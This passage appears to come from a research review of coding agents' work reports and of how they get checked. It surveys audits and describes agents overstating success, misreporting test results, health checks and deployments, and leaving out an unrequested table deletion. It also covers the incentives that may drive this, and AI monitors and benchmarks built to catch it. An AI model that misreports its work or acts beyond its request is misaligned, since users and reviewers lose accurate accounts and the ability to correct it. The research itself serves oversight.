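One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation, commands and results that came before it, and another verified the labels. They labeled a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, but not merely because the agent hadn't tested it. For example, one agent reported that installing a project's packages had created a file. The file was absent beforehand and the installation succeeded, but the agent never looked for it afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. They rejected another agent's claim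 to have built a list with "infinite scroll", because the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button.

When the evidence for a claim was missing, the researchers left the claim unresolved but still counted its report in the total of 435. Resolving those claims could raise the 37% but not lower it. Sampling error is about five percentage points in either direction. The sample also covers only developers who share their logs publicly, and it may omit sessions whose output the developer abandoned.

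The audit's data also give a measured share of false claims to compare with the 10% assumed in the cost model. The researchers tested a detection tool on 2,356 claims with settled labels, drawn from 409 of the reports. The tool's published accuracy figures imply that 484 of these claims, or 21%, were unfaithful.

Unfaithful claims were concentrated in a minority of reports. The average report had almost six settled claims, so if unfaithful claims had been spread at random, about 73% of reports would have contained at least one. The 57 worst reports held at least two-thirds of the unfaithful claims, or about six each. Finding one false claim is therefore a strong reason to distrust the rest of the report. But a typical report has six claims, so five checks cover most of it. The audit provides little evidence about reports with 200 claims, where spot checks were weakest in the cost model.

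### What the agents got wrong

To study the kinds of unfaithful claims, the researchers used a separate set of 395 claims. They drew these from 1,221 instances of inaccurate reporting that Tang and colleagues had identified from developers' complaints, keeping only those where a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then conceded or corrected it.

An admission is weak evidence by itself because a model may give in to a mistaken user, so the researchers also compared each claim with the record. The record was insufficient for 56 claims, and they sorted the other 339 into four categories. Two researchers coded the claims independently and agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.76.

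| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised the user all the results, but the search page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported "All clean" after keeping only the line of a code checker's output that counted the files checked |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound, though no test had isolated it |
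| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. Among claims that overstated success, the most common problem was that the agent said the work was complete when part of it was missing (110 claims). In another 71, the behavior the agent claimed failed under some condition that its claim covered. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result, such as a successful edit, as proof that the whole feature worked.

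One agent had to resolve conflicts in a contributor's pull request. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done." The user objected that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's copy. The agent tried another branch name, which didn't help, then found the right repository and pushed the merge there. Rerunning the 225 tests would not have exposed the problem, because they didn't check where the code was pushed.

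In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The report was based on a real health check that had passed, but the check named an older version of the code. Later checks found the old program still running and the new one not yet started. A reviewer who opened the health check would have seen a pass, and would have had to compare version identifiers to notice the error.

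In both cases, the agent had real evidence from work it had done, but the evidence did not apply to the claim. A reviewer who looked for invented tests would therefore miss many unfaithful claims, and would do better to check which version, location or conditions each result refers to.

The category shares cover only claims that users noticed and challenged. A user soon finds out that a promised feature doesn't work, but may never learn that an explanation of an old bug was wrong. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69% of all unfaithful claims.

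Many unfaithful claims probably go unchallenged. The 1,221 instances amount to about 21 per 100 SWE-chat sessions, but the audit found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports it examined. It examined only one report per session, and many sessions contain several reports. Part of the gap could come from developers who fixed a problem without commenting, or from mistakes too small to mention. In one report, for example, the agent miscounted some files, but its comparison of two directories was still usable.

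### What it costs to sort out a false claim

In the 286 cases where the researchers could tell when work on the problem ended, dealing with it after the report took an average of 4.3 user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. Half of the cases took less than 5.6 minutes, but one in ten took more than 32 minutes.

Those minutes include only the time when the model was responding or its tools were running. They leave out the gaps between the agent's output and the user's next message, when the user reads, thinks, tries the program and types, so they don't measure review time. If each message took a person three minutes, which is only a guess, the average case would add about 13 minutes of human work to the agent's time.

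Some of this work would have been necessary even with an accurate report. If the agent with the 225 tests had reported that it had not yet updated the pull request, someone would still have had to find the right repository. The figures therefore overstate how much work the false claim itself caused. But they also leave out false claims that no user caught. Those take no messages to sort out, but the errors behind them can do much more harm.

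Users in these cases were also unhappier. An AI model, whose labels the researchers reviewed, rated 40% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in other sessions. After the initial challenge, the rate was still 31%. But many of these users also had software that didn't work, so the report may not have been their main complaint.

### What the audit does not count

The researchers judged only the statements in each report, so they did not measure omissions. If the shop's agent corrected its claim about the tests, its report could pass the audit without mentioning the deleted table. Counting important omissions as well as false claims could raise the share of faulty reports, but these data don't show by how much.

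*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage omissions. In one case, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had missed one, a chart button. A good correction would list the six places it had updated and state that the chart button was missed. Deleting the sentence would also remove the error, but the user would know less about the work.

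### Why the pull request audit found only 1.7%

The score used by Gong and colleagues missed some mismatches, so the true rate for pull request descriptions may be as high as 4.6%. The rate for work reports is still about eight times that. A large gap is unsurprising because the audits differ in three ways.

Gong and colleagues compared descriptions only with the changed code, but a work report also covers tests, deployments and causes. The agent that pushed to the wrong branch could have described its merge perfectly, and the health check for the older version would not appear in any diff.

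Gong and colleagues also used a higher threshold, flagging a description only if it was a poor match overall, while one unfaithful claim was enough to count a work report as affected. If the threshold were three such claims, the share of affected reports would fall from 37% to 13%.

The work report audit also counted claims that went beyond the evidence, even if they might be true. Suppose an agent tests a program only with a simulated connection, then reports that it will start normally. That claim is unsupported even if the program does start. Comparing the description with the diff would find nothing wrong.

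The agents and dates also differed, so these three differences may not explain the whole gap. For someone reviewing a pull request, the lower figure roughly indicates how often a description plainly doesn't match the code. The 37% is a better guide to how often a full report contains at least one statement that needs correcting.

### Reports after hours of work

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to longer assignments. They had coding agents build new agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, or tune existing ones for a higher score. The builder agents had up to 8 hours to build a new agent and up to 16 to tune one. The researchers compared the builders' final reports with the builders' actions, the files they delivered and the feedback they received. They counted a report as unsupported only if this record contradicted it.

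| | Building an agent | Tuning an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports asserting completion | 23 | 17 |
| Contradicted by the record | 6 | 3 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Contradicted by the record | 0 | 0 |

The record contradicted nine of the 61 reports (15%), and all nine were among the 40 that asserted completion, a rate of 23%. If the contradicted reports had fallen at random among the 61, the chance that all nine asserted completion would be less than 2%. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with reports that assert completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure, but 21 are too few to rule out an error rate of 13%.

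In one report that the record contradicted, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its final program worked on both examples it had been given, but it had never run the version it delivered. In another, GPT-5.5 described improvements from the fourth round of tuning, but the version it delivered came from the third round and lacked them. Longer runs create more versions to mix up, though this audit doesn't show that such errors become more frequent.

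An agent can also report accurately on poor work. In 11 of the building runs, the agents' products scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples available during development, but averaged 9.9 on new cases. A builder that reported its development score correctly would pass the audit. Even after checking every claim in its report, reviewers would still need to test the product on new cases.

Some of the products also misreported their own work. In another set of assignments, builders extended existing agents, and the researchers ran 33 of the extended agents on six new cases each. Thirteen of them reported, in at least one case, an outcome that their own logs or the state of the system contradicted.

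The highest rates of unfaithful reports come from tasks designed to make agents fail. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on tasks whose intended route was blocked, for example by a missing file or a failed download. The researchers counted a report as faithful if the agent either reported the failure or disclosed that it had used another source. With an ordinary prompt, Gemma3-12B instead implied in 58% of the runs they could judge that it had completed the task as required, and Qwen3-8B did so in 74%.

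These percentages can't be compared with the 37%, because most real tasks are possible and most developers use larger models. The percentages are more informative about what happens once a task has failed. The error rate can be low across all reports but much higher among reports on failed runs, where a reviewer most needs accuracy.

### Whether errors grow with the length of a run

The 435-report audit does not break down its results by run length, so it cannot show whether a report on a 1,000-step run is less reliable than one on a 100-step run. A longer report would contain more unfaithful claims even if the rate stayed at 21% of claims, but the rate could also rise or fall.

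Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions, including many from code editors, and used an AI model to find problems that developers had complained about. Inaccurate reporting accounted for 27% of the problems on the command line and 20% in editors. Developers tend to hand over broader tasks on the command line, so the difference could be indirect evidence that reports get worse when agents work more independently.

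However, problems overall were less frequent on the command line, at about 5 per 100 user messages compared with 13 in editors. Multiplying these rates by the share of problems that concerned reporting gives roughly 1.4 complaints about reporting per 100 messages on the command line and 2.7 in editors. The two settings also involve different agents and tasks, and one message may start much more work on the command line, so these figures can't show whether length matters.

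*Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027) provides some limited evidence against steady growth. They gave the same model records of the same coding task from different harnesses and asked it to predict how the task would develop over up to 20 steps. They then measured how far the predictions diverged on a scale from 0 to 1. Average divergence was 0.41 after one step and 0.45 after 20, with small rises and falls in between.

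This stability is partly due to the measure. Two of its five components, which compare the recommended next action and the constraints on the task, started at or near the maximum and could hardly rise. Disagreement about numerical forecasts rose from 0.04 to 0.13. More importantly, the model only imagined the steps, and Yi and Song compared its predictions with each other rather than with what was true, so an agent could form the same false belief under every harness and still score zero for disagreement.

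The 95 failed runs from the cost model give more reason for concern. Mistakes in these runs typically began early. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run ended. Agents left this evidence unused in 88% of those cases. An agent or a tool raised an alarm in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contained only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover. But it does show that more steps and more evidence don't automatically correct an early mistake, which could end up in the final report.

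### Whether false notes carry into later sessions

A false claim in a progress note can outlast the conversation. In one of the admitted cases, an agent added four tasks to a list of six and reported that there were now 14. The wrong number was also in STATE.md, a file used to track the project. The user asked how the total had jumped, and the agent recounted, found ten and corrected the file. Without that question, a later session could have started from the wrong number.

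This case shows how a false claim can enter a note, but not whether it misled a later agent. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* leaves that question to future research. The experiments with chained notes in the cost model measured the loss of true facts, which is a different problem.

Tang and colleagues found that 52% of sessions had a problem when the previous session in the same repository had one of any kind, compared with 34% when the previous session had none. Inaccurate reporting was among the problems that tended to repeat. A false note from the earlier session could cause this, but so could a difficult project, a weak agent or a developer who complains readily. To separate these causes, researchers would have to trace a particular false statement from one session into the next.

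Errors are probably easier for agents to recover from when a tool can reveal them. Among problems whose resolution was visible in the logs, agents corrected only 3% without the developer stepping in. For faulty commands and tool calls, the figure was 20%, probably because the tool often returns an error message. By the same reasoning, an agent that reads a false "all tests pass" in a note will discover the mistake if it reruns the tests, but it can't check a note about a one-off event like the shop's table deletion by rerunning the event.

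### Mistakes and deliberate misreporting

Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of developers' complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. The share could have grown even if agents did not misreport their work more often, because complaints of all kinds became rarer per message over the same period. Command-line sessions, where the share is higher, also became more common in the data. Within either command-line or editor sessions alone, the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

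The log of a run can show that a claim in the agent's report is false, and sometimes that the agent had already received evidence against it. It doesn't directly show why the model wrote the claim. In 48% of the inaccurate reports that Tang and colleagues identified, the AI model that labeled them could not determine even the immediate cause from the log.

Many of the inaccurate reports look like mistakes. The agent that pushed to the wrong branch had done nearly all the work and fixed the delivery when challenged. In AgentSWE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although one had scored 36 and 22. This error made its work look worse, but the report also made the work look better by leaving out four tasks on which the delivered version had done worse.

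A false final answer may come from the harness rather than the agent. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one public dataset, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent and the harness had then produced an answer, which a reviewer would have read as the agent's conclusion.

Other cases are harder to attribute to missing information. In AgentSWE, Qwen3.6 called its research agent complete and stated that all the citations worked. One round earlier, the feedback had reported scores of 5 out of 100 on both examples and no matching citations. The model may have believed that its latest changes had solved the problem, written a standard success message without checking, or claimed success despite registering the failure, and the record fits all three explanations.

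Training could lead agents to write misleading reports without any plan to deceive. Tang and colleagues hypothesize that training may favor confident claims of completion because AI developers can measure working code more easily than honest reporting. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites a related example, in which a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output. An AI judge gave the output higher scores, although the model's predictions were no more accurate.

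An agent's instructions also affect how accurately it reports its work. When Xu and colleagues replaced their ordinary prompt with one that asked agents to report failures and limitations, false completion reports fell from 74% to 33% for Qwen3-8B and from 58% to 38% for Gemma3-12B. The new prompt may have led the models to examine their evidence more carefully, rather than to disclose something they would otherwise have hidden. For this reason, Xu and colleagues define the problem as a mismatch between report and record, and do not treat it as proof of deception.

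A reviewer can't convert a general safety rating into the probability that an ordinary work report is false. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm related to alignment as low, up from very low.

A better test of intent would keep the run the same and change only the consequences of reporting failure. Researchers could give a model the same record of a failed task in every trial, but tell it in some trials that reporting failure will end the project and in others that it will bring help. If the model reported success more often when told the project would end, that would show that incentives affect its reports, but not necessarily that it consciously aims to mislead.

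If false claims in a report are mistakes, reviewers can study past errors and concentrate on the kinds of claims that are most often wrong, such as those about version numbers and untested conditions. But if an agent shapes its report to get past review, it may put false claims where reviewers don't usually look, so they would also need random checks that the agent can't predict.

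## Observations of review at work

Random checks take time, and reviewers have less time for each change when agents write most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company through this shift, using 196,212 pull requests and a panel of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of pull requests had the company's label for AI-authored work.

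### Twice as many requests per reviewer

The number of requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

Summaries that keep each review short don't solve this problem. In the cost model, reviewing a 100-step run from a summary took nine minutes. At that rate, reviewing one developer's monthly requests would have taken 3.2 hours in early 2025 and 6.6 hours in April 2026. The time needed to read every diff would have grown even more, because the median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

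The company coped mainly by relying on automated review.

| Approximate share of pull requests with | Before the goal | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of requests grew to 3.1 times its starting level, and people approved about half of them without comment throughout. The median reviewer continued to comment in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of all requests to about 32%.

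A reviewer who approves without comment may have read every line and found nothing to criticize, or may have read only the description. The study by He and colleagues had no record of what reviewers opened, so they couldn't tell whether good summaries were making reviews quicker or people were checking less.

The company's target may also have encouraged quick approvals, since delaying a request held down the number that management wanted to double. He and colleagues count the changes in review as a downside of adopting AI, but they have only one company's history, so they describe these trends without estimating how much of the change AI caused.

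They also compared AI-authored requests with other requests by the same developer in the same month. After June 2025, the AI-authored ones changed about 56% more lines. Even after adjusting for size, they took about 20% longer to be merged or closed after the first human review. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of review.

He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with AI-authored requests. But the 20% is elapsed time, which includes time spent waiting for a reply. The comparison also can't detect a decline in review that affected all requests in the same month, so it can show slightly more comments on AI-authored requests even while the share of requests receiving comments fell across the company.

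Company-wide completion times can also be misleading. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of merged requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this threshold then fell. For requests that received a written human comment, the threshold started at about 63 hours, peaked at 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The company sped up because fewer requests went through careful review, not because careful review became faster. A team that introduced summaries during those months could easily have credited them with the improvement.

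### What flat revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company and did not rise when individual developers started using AI. If reviewers had been missing more errors, developers might have had to revert more changes.

He and colleagues reasonably consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If reviewers had started approving many changes that immediately broke the product, engineers would probably have undone more of them.

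The revert rate is weaker evidence about errors that are harder to notice. It depends on how many errors get past review and what share of them lead people to undo the change. If errors per request doubled but that share halved, the revert rate would stay the same. The share could fall if an agent can write a repair in minutes, because a team would then have less reason to undo the original change.

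At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many requests of all kinds. They couldn't tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones. They sorted requests partly by title, and AI tools write titles in a more uniform format, so some of the increase may come from fixes being easier to recognize.

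Another check is somewhat reassuring. In the two weeks after an AI-authored request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This check misses fixes by other people and bugs that take longer to find. He and colleagues also didn't know which files each fix changed, so they couldn't match fixes to the requests that had introduced the bugs.

After June 2025, requests labeled as AI-authored in the paper were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, meaning requests that undo an earlier change. This figure doesn't measure how often people had to undo the AI's work.

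Many errors would never lead to a revert. The Codex fix for wavesurfer.js never stored its data, so the program stayed as slow as before and users had no new problem to report. Reverting the shop agent's pull request would restore the old query but not the deleted table. The silent defects that people often missed in the laboratory could also stay in a product for months before an unusual case exposed them.

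The number of reverts can also grow while their rate stays flat. By the same estimate, reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, more slowly than requests overall. The number of failures affects customers, whatever share of the company's changes they represent.

### Review delays at hundreds of firms

Reviewers at other companies seem to have responded differently. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, assuming the firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways. They used data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams.

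Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports figures from the paper's November 14 revision. The revised estimates of the effects of adopting coding agents differ considerably from those in the August version.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data run until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
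| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Small, not statistically significant | +13.7%, borderline |

An issue is an entry in a team's task-tracking system, such as a bug to fix or a feature to build. Teams mark an issue as resolved once the work is in use, so the number of resolved issues is a better measure of finished work than lines of code. In the August version, Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change, so firms are unlikely to have been resolving a similar number of much larger issues.

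The August version ruled out an increase in resolved issues of more than 12%, but the November estimate is 13.7%. The newer data cover five more months, when agents were more capable, and a somewhat different set of firms, so both results could be right for their own period. The size of the effect on finished work is still uncertain, but in both versions finished work grew much less than code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found an even larger gap. By the time developers had autonomous agents, AI had raised their commits by 180% but their software releases by only 30%. The paper attributes the gap to human bottlenecks in general, which could include planning and testing as well as review.

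Chen and Stratton have more direct evidence about review. In the November version, the time from submitting a request to getting approval rose by 56.1% after firms adopted agents. Requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. The August version also reports that a larger share of code changes needed revision.

Woodruff withdrew an earlier claim because of these numbers. He had said that most teams respond to large volumes of AI code by approving it without much thought. He and his colleagues found something closer to that claim at their company. The difference may be due to the company's target for merged requests, or to its decision to let automated review replace much human review. Chen and Stratton found that 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but that people still did most of the reviewing. Their average could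 also reflect a split, with reviewers writing many comments on a few difficult requests and approving the rest without any.

Chen and Stratton also estimate that firms' review labor rose by 43.4% while their coding labor fell by 22.7%. If the review figure is comparable with the 35.7% rise in pull requests, each request took only about 6% more labor to review, though approval took 56.1% longer. Most of the added delay would then be time when nobody was working on the request. A summary that saved minutes of reading would shorten this delay only indirectly, by freeing reviewers to start on the next request sooner.

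A summary might help more if it let people who don't already know the code review it. According to Woodruff, 82.8% of the reviews in the data were done by people who already knew the code. A developer who had never worked on the shop's billing system could learn from the agent's summary why the monthly report was wrong. But they would be less likely than a colleague in billing to know that "tmp_invoices" held rows someone needed, even if the summary mentioned deleting it.

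Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Like reverts, bug reports only capture problems that someone notices. The data don't include outages either, although one engineer interviewed for the study described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company began requiring senior approval for such code.

The paper ends with a five-year simulation in which software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps improving at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. A summary that made checking faster would therefore be very valuable. Woodruff worries that managers will see the larger number and make approval easier instead, which would look the same on a chart of approval times.

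### What developers report about their checking

In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, 17 developers described setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning with it, sometimes watching it run, and reviewing the finished work. Twelve of them worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and most of the 17 had at least seven years of programming experience.

These developers found agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. A reviewer who trusted passing tests in this way on the shop's pull request would be relying on the one false sentence in the summary.

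*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a larger survey, which suggests that partial understanding is common. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe their human reviewers can't keep up.

In the survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of the code without understanding every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

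A reviewer who had read a good change summary and skimmed the diff would likely understand the intent of a change but not its details. Kerner does not report whether respondents had done this, and a person can reach the same partial understanding by skimming the code alone. That understanding may be enough for a minor change, but 68% of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer attention. In the cost model, a summary saves time safely only if it helps the reviewer identify those changes.

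Respondents were also more likely to say that review had slowed since their organizations adopted AI (38%) than that it had sped up (25%). Part of the slowdown may be due to larger pull requests, which 67% of respondents reported.

The survey answers may overstate how much manual review happens. At the company He and colleagues studied, almost a third of requests had no recorded human review. The two results don't contradict each other, because the survey covered other organizations and asked about code rather than individual requests. But survey respondents may describe their team's policy rather than what it does, which isn't a problem with logs.

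Many agents used at work may not need summaries, because their runs are short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) found that 68% of the deployed agent systems it studied ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At the cost model's twelve seconds a step, a person could read all ten steps in two minutes, less than the three minutes the model allows for reading a summary. We can therefore learn little from most of these systems about reviewing a run of 1,000 steps. The finding is about a year old, and today's agents can work on much longer tasks.

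### Time spent reading

None of these studies isolates the effect of summaries. They mostly measure queues, comments and merges, and none records how long a reviewer spent on an agent's description before approving the change.

Screen recordings come closer to measuring attention. METR recorded some of the developers in a 2025 experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. On AI-assisted tasks, the recorded developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting the AI's output, according to *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower*, a news report. They worked alongside early-2025 tools rather than returning to a finished run, so the share could be very different now. The figure also covers the AI's output in general, not its summaries specifically.

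Kerner cites a 2026 survey by the software company BairesDev in which 67% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. They may have had more code to review, so the survey doesn't show whether each review took longer.

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers on GitHub and found that pull request descriptions grew by 76.8% after the developers' projects adopted agents. Longer descriptions may take longer to read, but they could still save time overall if they answered questions that the reviewer would otherwise have to investigate. Awan's figure measures only length, so it doesn't show whether they do.

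Reviews in these projects also became faster, less detailed and more likely to end in approval. Awan found the same changes among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, and concludes that they reflect a wider trend in software development. The changes may therefore not be due to longer descriptions, or to the fading attention that Yu and colleagues inferred from reviewers' growing rate of approval.

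The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study, but it doesn't settle the question, because developers in the comparison projects may have used AI without leaving a trace in the repository. Yu and colleagues also found that approval of human-written requests fell in the projects they studied, which doesn't fit a general trend toward leniency. But Awan found that reviews were getting shorter in projects without agents too, so a team can't assume that its new summaries shortened its reviews.

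## Tests of tools that check or replace the agent's own account

A reviewer who has no time to read a long run can hand part of the checking to a second AI system. That system can compare the agent's report with the record of the run and flag claims that look false, or it can ignore the report and pick out the parts of the record that a person should see. Researchers tested both approaches in autumn 2026, and both usually did better than giving a model the same material and asking it to find problems.

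### Checking a report claim by claim

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, the audit that found unfaithful claims in 37% of work reports, also introduces FaithDetector, a tool for detecting them. The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and receives the complete report and the trajectory that led up to it. It receives nothing from after the report, so it can't rely on a user's later complaint to identify unfaithful claims.

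FaithDetector first picks out the claims in the report that the trajectory could confirm or contradict. It then compares each claim with the commands, results and files in the trajectory, looking for the kinds of error found in the audit, such as a test result from an older version of the code. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and a reason, so a reviewer can go straight to the relevant steps.

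In the shop example, the tool would compare the claim "all tests pass" with the test runs. It should flag the claim and point to the runs before and after the final change.

The researchers used the audit's 2,356 settled claims to compare FaithDetector with a plain request to the same model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" For the plain request, the model could search the same trajectory but had no list of error types or set answer format.

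| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Recall: share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Out of 100 unfaithful claims: flagged | 87 | 60 |
| Out of 100 unfaithful claims: missed | 13 | 40 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged along with them | 9 | 16 |

The error types may not explain the whole difference. A model answering the plain request could mention the worst problems and stop, and the researchers counted every claim it didn't mention as unflagged. Making the model go through all the claims might alone have removed much of the difference.

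Some false alarms are quick to resolve. The audit had accepted the claim about a file created by installing packages, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. A reviewer could check for the file by opening the folder.

On reports this short, the cost model's five random checks would cover about 87% of the false claims. FaithDetector also catches 87%, but it flags only about 1.1 claims per report. At a minute per check, a reviewer who checked only the flagged claims would catch about as many errors and save almost four minutes per report.

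On a long report, FaithDetector would mainly improve the chance of catching an error. If one claim in 200 were false, the tool would flag about five claims at the measured rates, and these would include the false one 87% of the time, compared with 2.5% for five claims checked at random. But if 21% of the claims were false, as in the audit, it would flag about 39 claims and miss five or six false ones, so review time would still grow with the length of the report. These projections assume the tool is as accurate on 200 claims as on six.

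FaithDetector checks only the claims that appear in the report. The report doesn't mention the shop's deleted table, so FaithDetector would have no claim to compare with the record and would miss the omission.

Agents could also make their reports easier to check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* suggests that an agent that has tested a program only with a simulated connection should report that this test passed and that startup in the real program still needs to be checked. The user would then know exactly what to try, though nobody has yet tested whether this wording changes what people do.

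### Building a view from the record

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) bypass the agent's summary. Their program, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, reorganizes the record of the run so that a second model, the monitor, can pick out decisions the user should confirm. The program doesn't use a language model, so the same record always produces the same graph.

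The program first extracts pieces of evidence from a trajectory. Each paragraph of the agent's text and each tool call with its result is one piece. Every piece keeps its original wording and a link to its place in the record. The program then groups pieces into "behaviors", which connect what the user asked for, what the agent did about it and what it replied. It relies on cues such as matching identifiers and doesn't interpret the text. Finally, it groups behaviors by task, links related tasks, and gives the monitor the result.

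For code, a behavior connects a condition, an operation and a result, as in "if the invoice falls in this month, add its amount and return the total". The program ranks the files by how closely they match the project's written requirements, and the monitor chooses which to open. The monitor then sees the functions that the requirements mention and those directly connected to them.

In the shop example, the graph would place the table deletion next to the developer's request, and a monitor might notice that nobody had asked for the deletion. But all 60 steps respond to a single message, so grouping them by request would probably not narrow the search much.

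Sun and colleagues also built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, with three parts of 100 cases each. In the first part, they deleted four or five requirements from each project's documentation but left the code that implemented them. The monitor had to find these undocumented requirements, such as how to score unanswered questions. This resembles an agent filling a gap in its instructions without telling the user.

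In the second part, they made five changes to each project that contradicted its documentation but passed all its existing tests. A change might replace an exact comparison with a looser one. For each change, they confirmed that the behavior differed by writing a new test that passed on the original code and failed on the altered code.

The third part uses real coding sessions from SWE-chat, cut off just before a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it. In each cell below, the first score is for a monitor reading the original material and the second is for the same monitor using the graph. Scores run from 0 to 1.

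| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirements found | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.48 → 0.53 |
| Silent changes located | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.56 → 0.71 |
| Users' objections: decision named | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| Users' objections: evidence cited | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.57 |

The score for omitted requirements combines the share of the monitor's findings that were right with the share of the omitted requirements it found. The score for silent changes measures the overlap between the lines the monitor pointed to and the lines that changed, with no credit for the wrong file or function. For users' objections, a monitor got 1 point for naming the same decision as the human-reviewed answer and half a point for a partial match. The last row is the share of sessions where the monitor cited at least one correct piece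 of evidence. Two language models graded the first and third rows, and the researchers averaged their grades.

The graph helped most with locating silent changes. On the real sessions, each of these three monitors found correct evidence in six more cases out of 100 with the graph. GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved at naming the decision, and another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, got slightly worse. The monitors ran with reasoning off or set to low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

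Monitors also do worse on long records. Monitors reading the original material cited correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third, averaged over GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. With the graph, the figure for the longest third rose to 53%. In all the failures on real sessions that Sun and colleagues examined, the monitor received the relevant events but failed to identify which decision mattered.

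False alarms are a bigger obstacle in ordinary use. Every session in the main test contained a decision worth raising, so Sun and colleagues ran another test in which half did not. Using the graph, GLM-5.3 raised an alarm in 54% of the sessions with such a decision and 16% of those without one. The figures were 58% and 30% for Kimi K3, and 94% and 84% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

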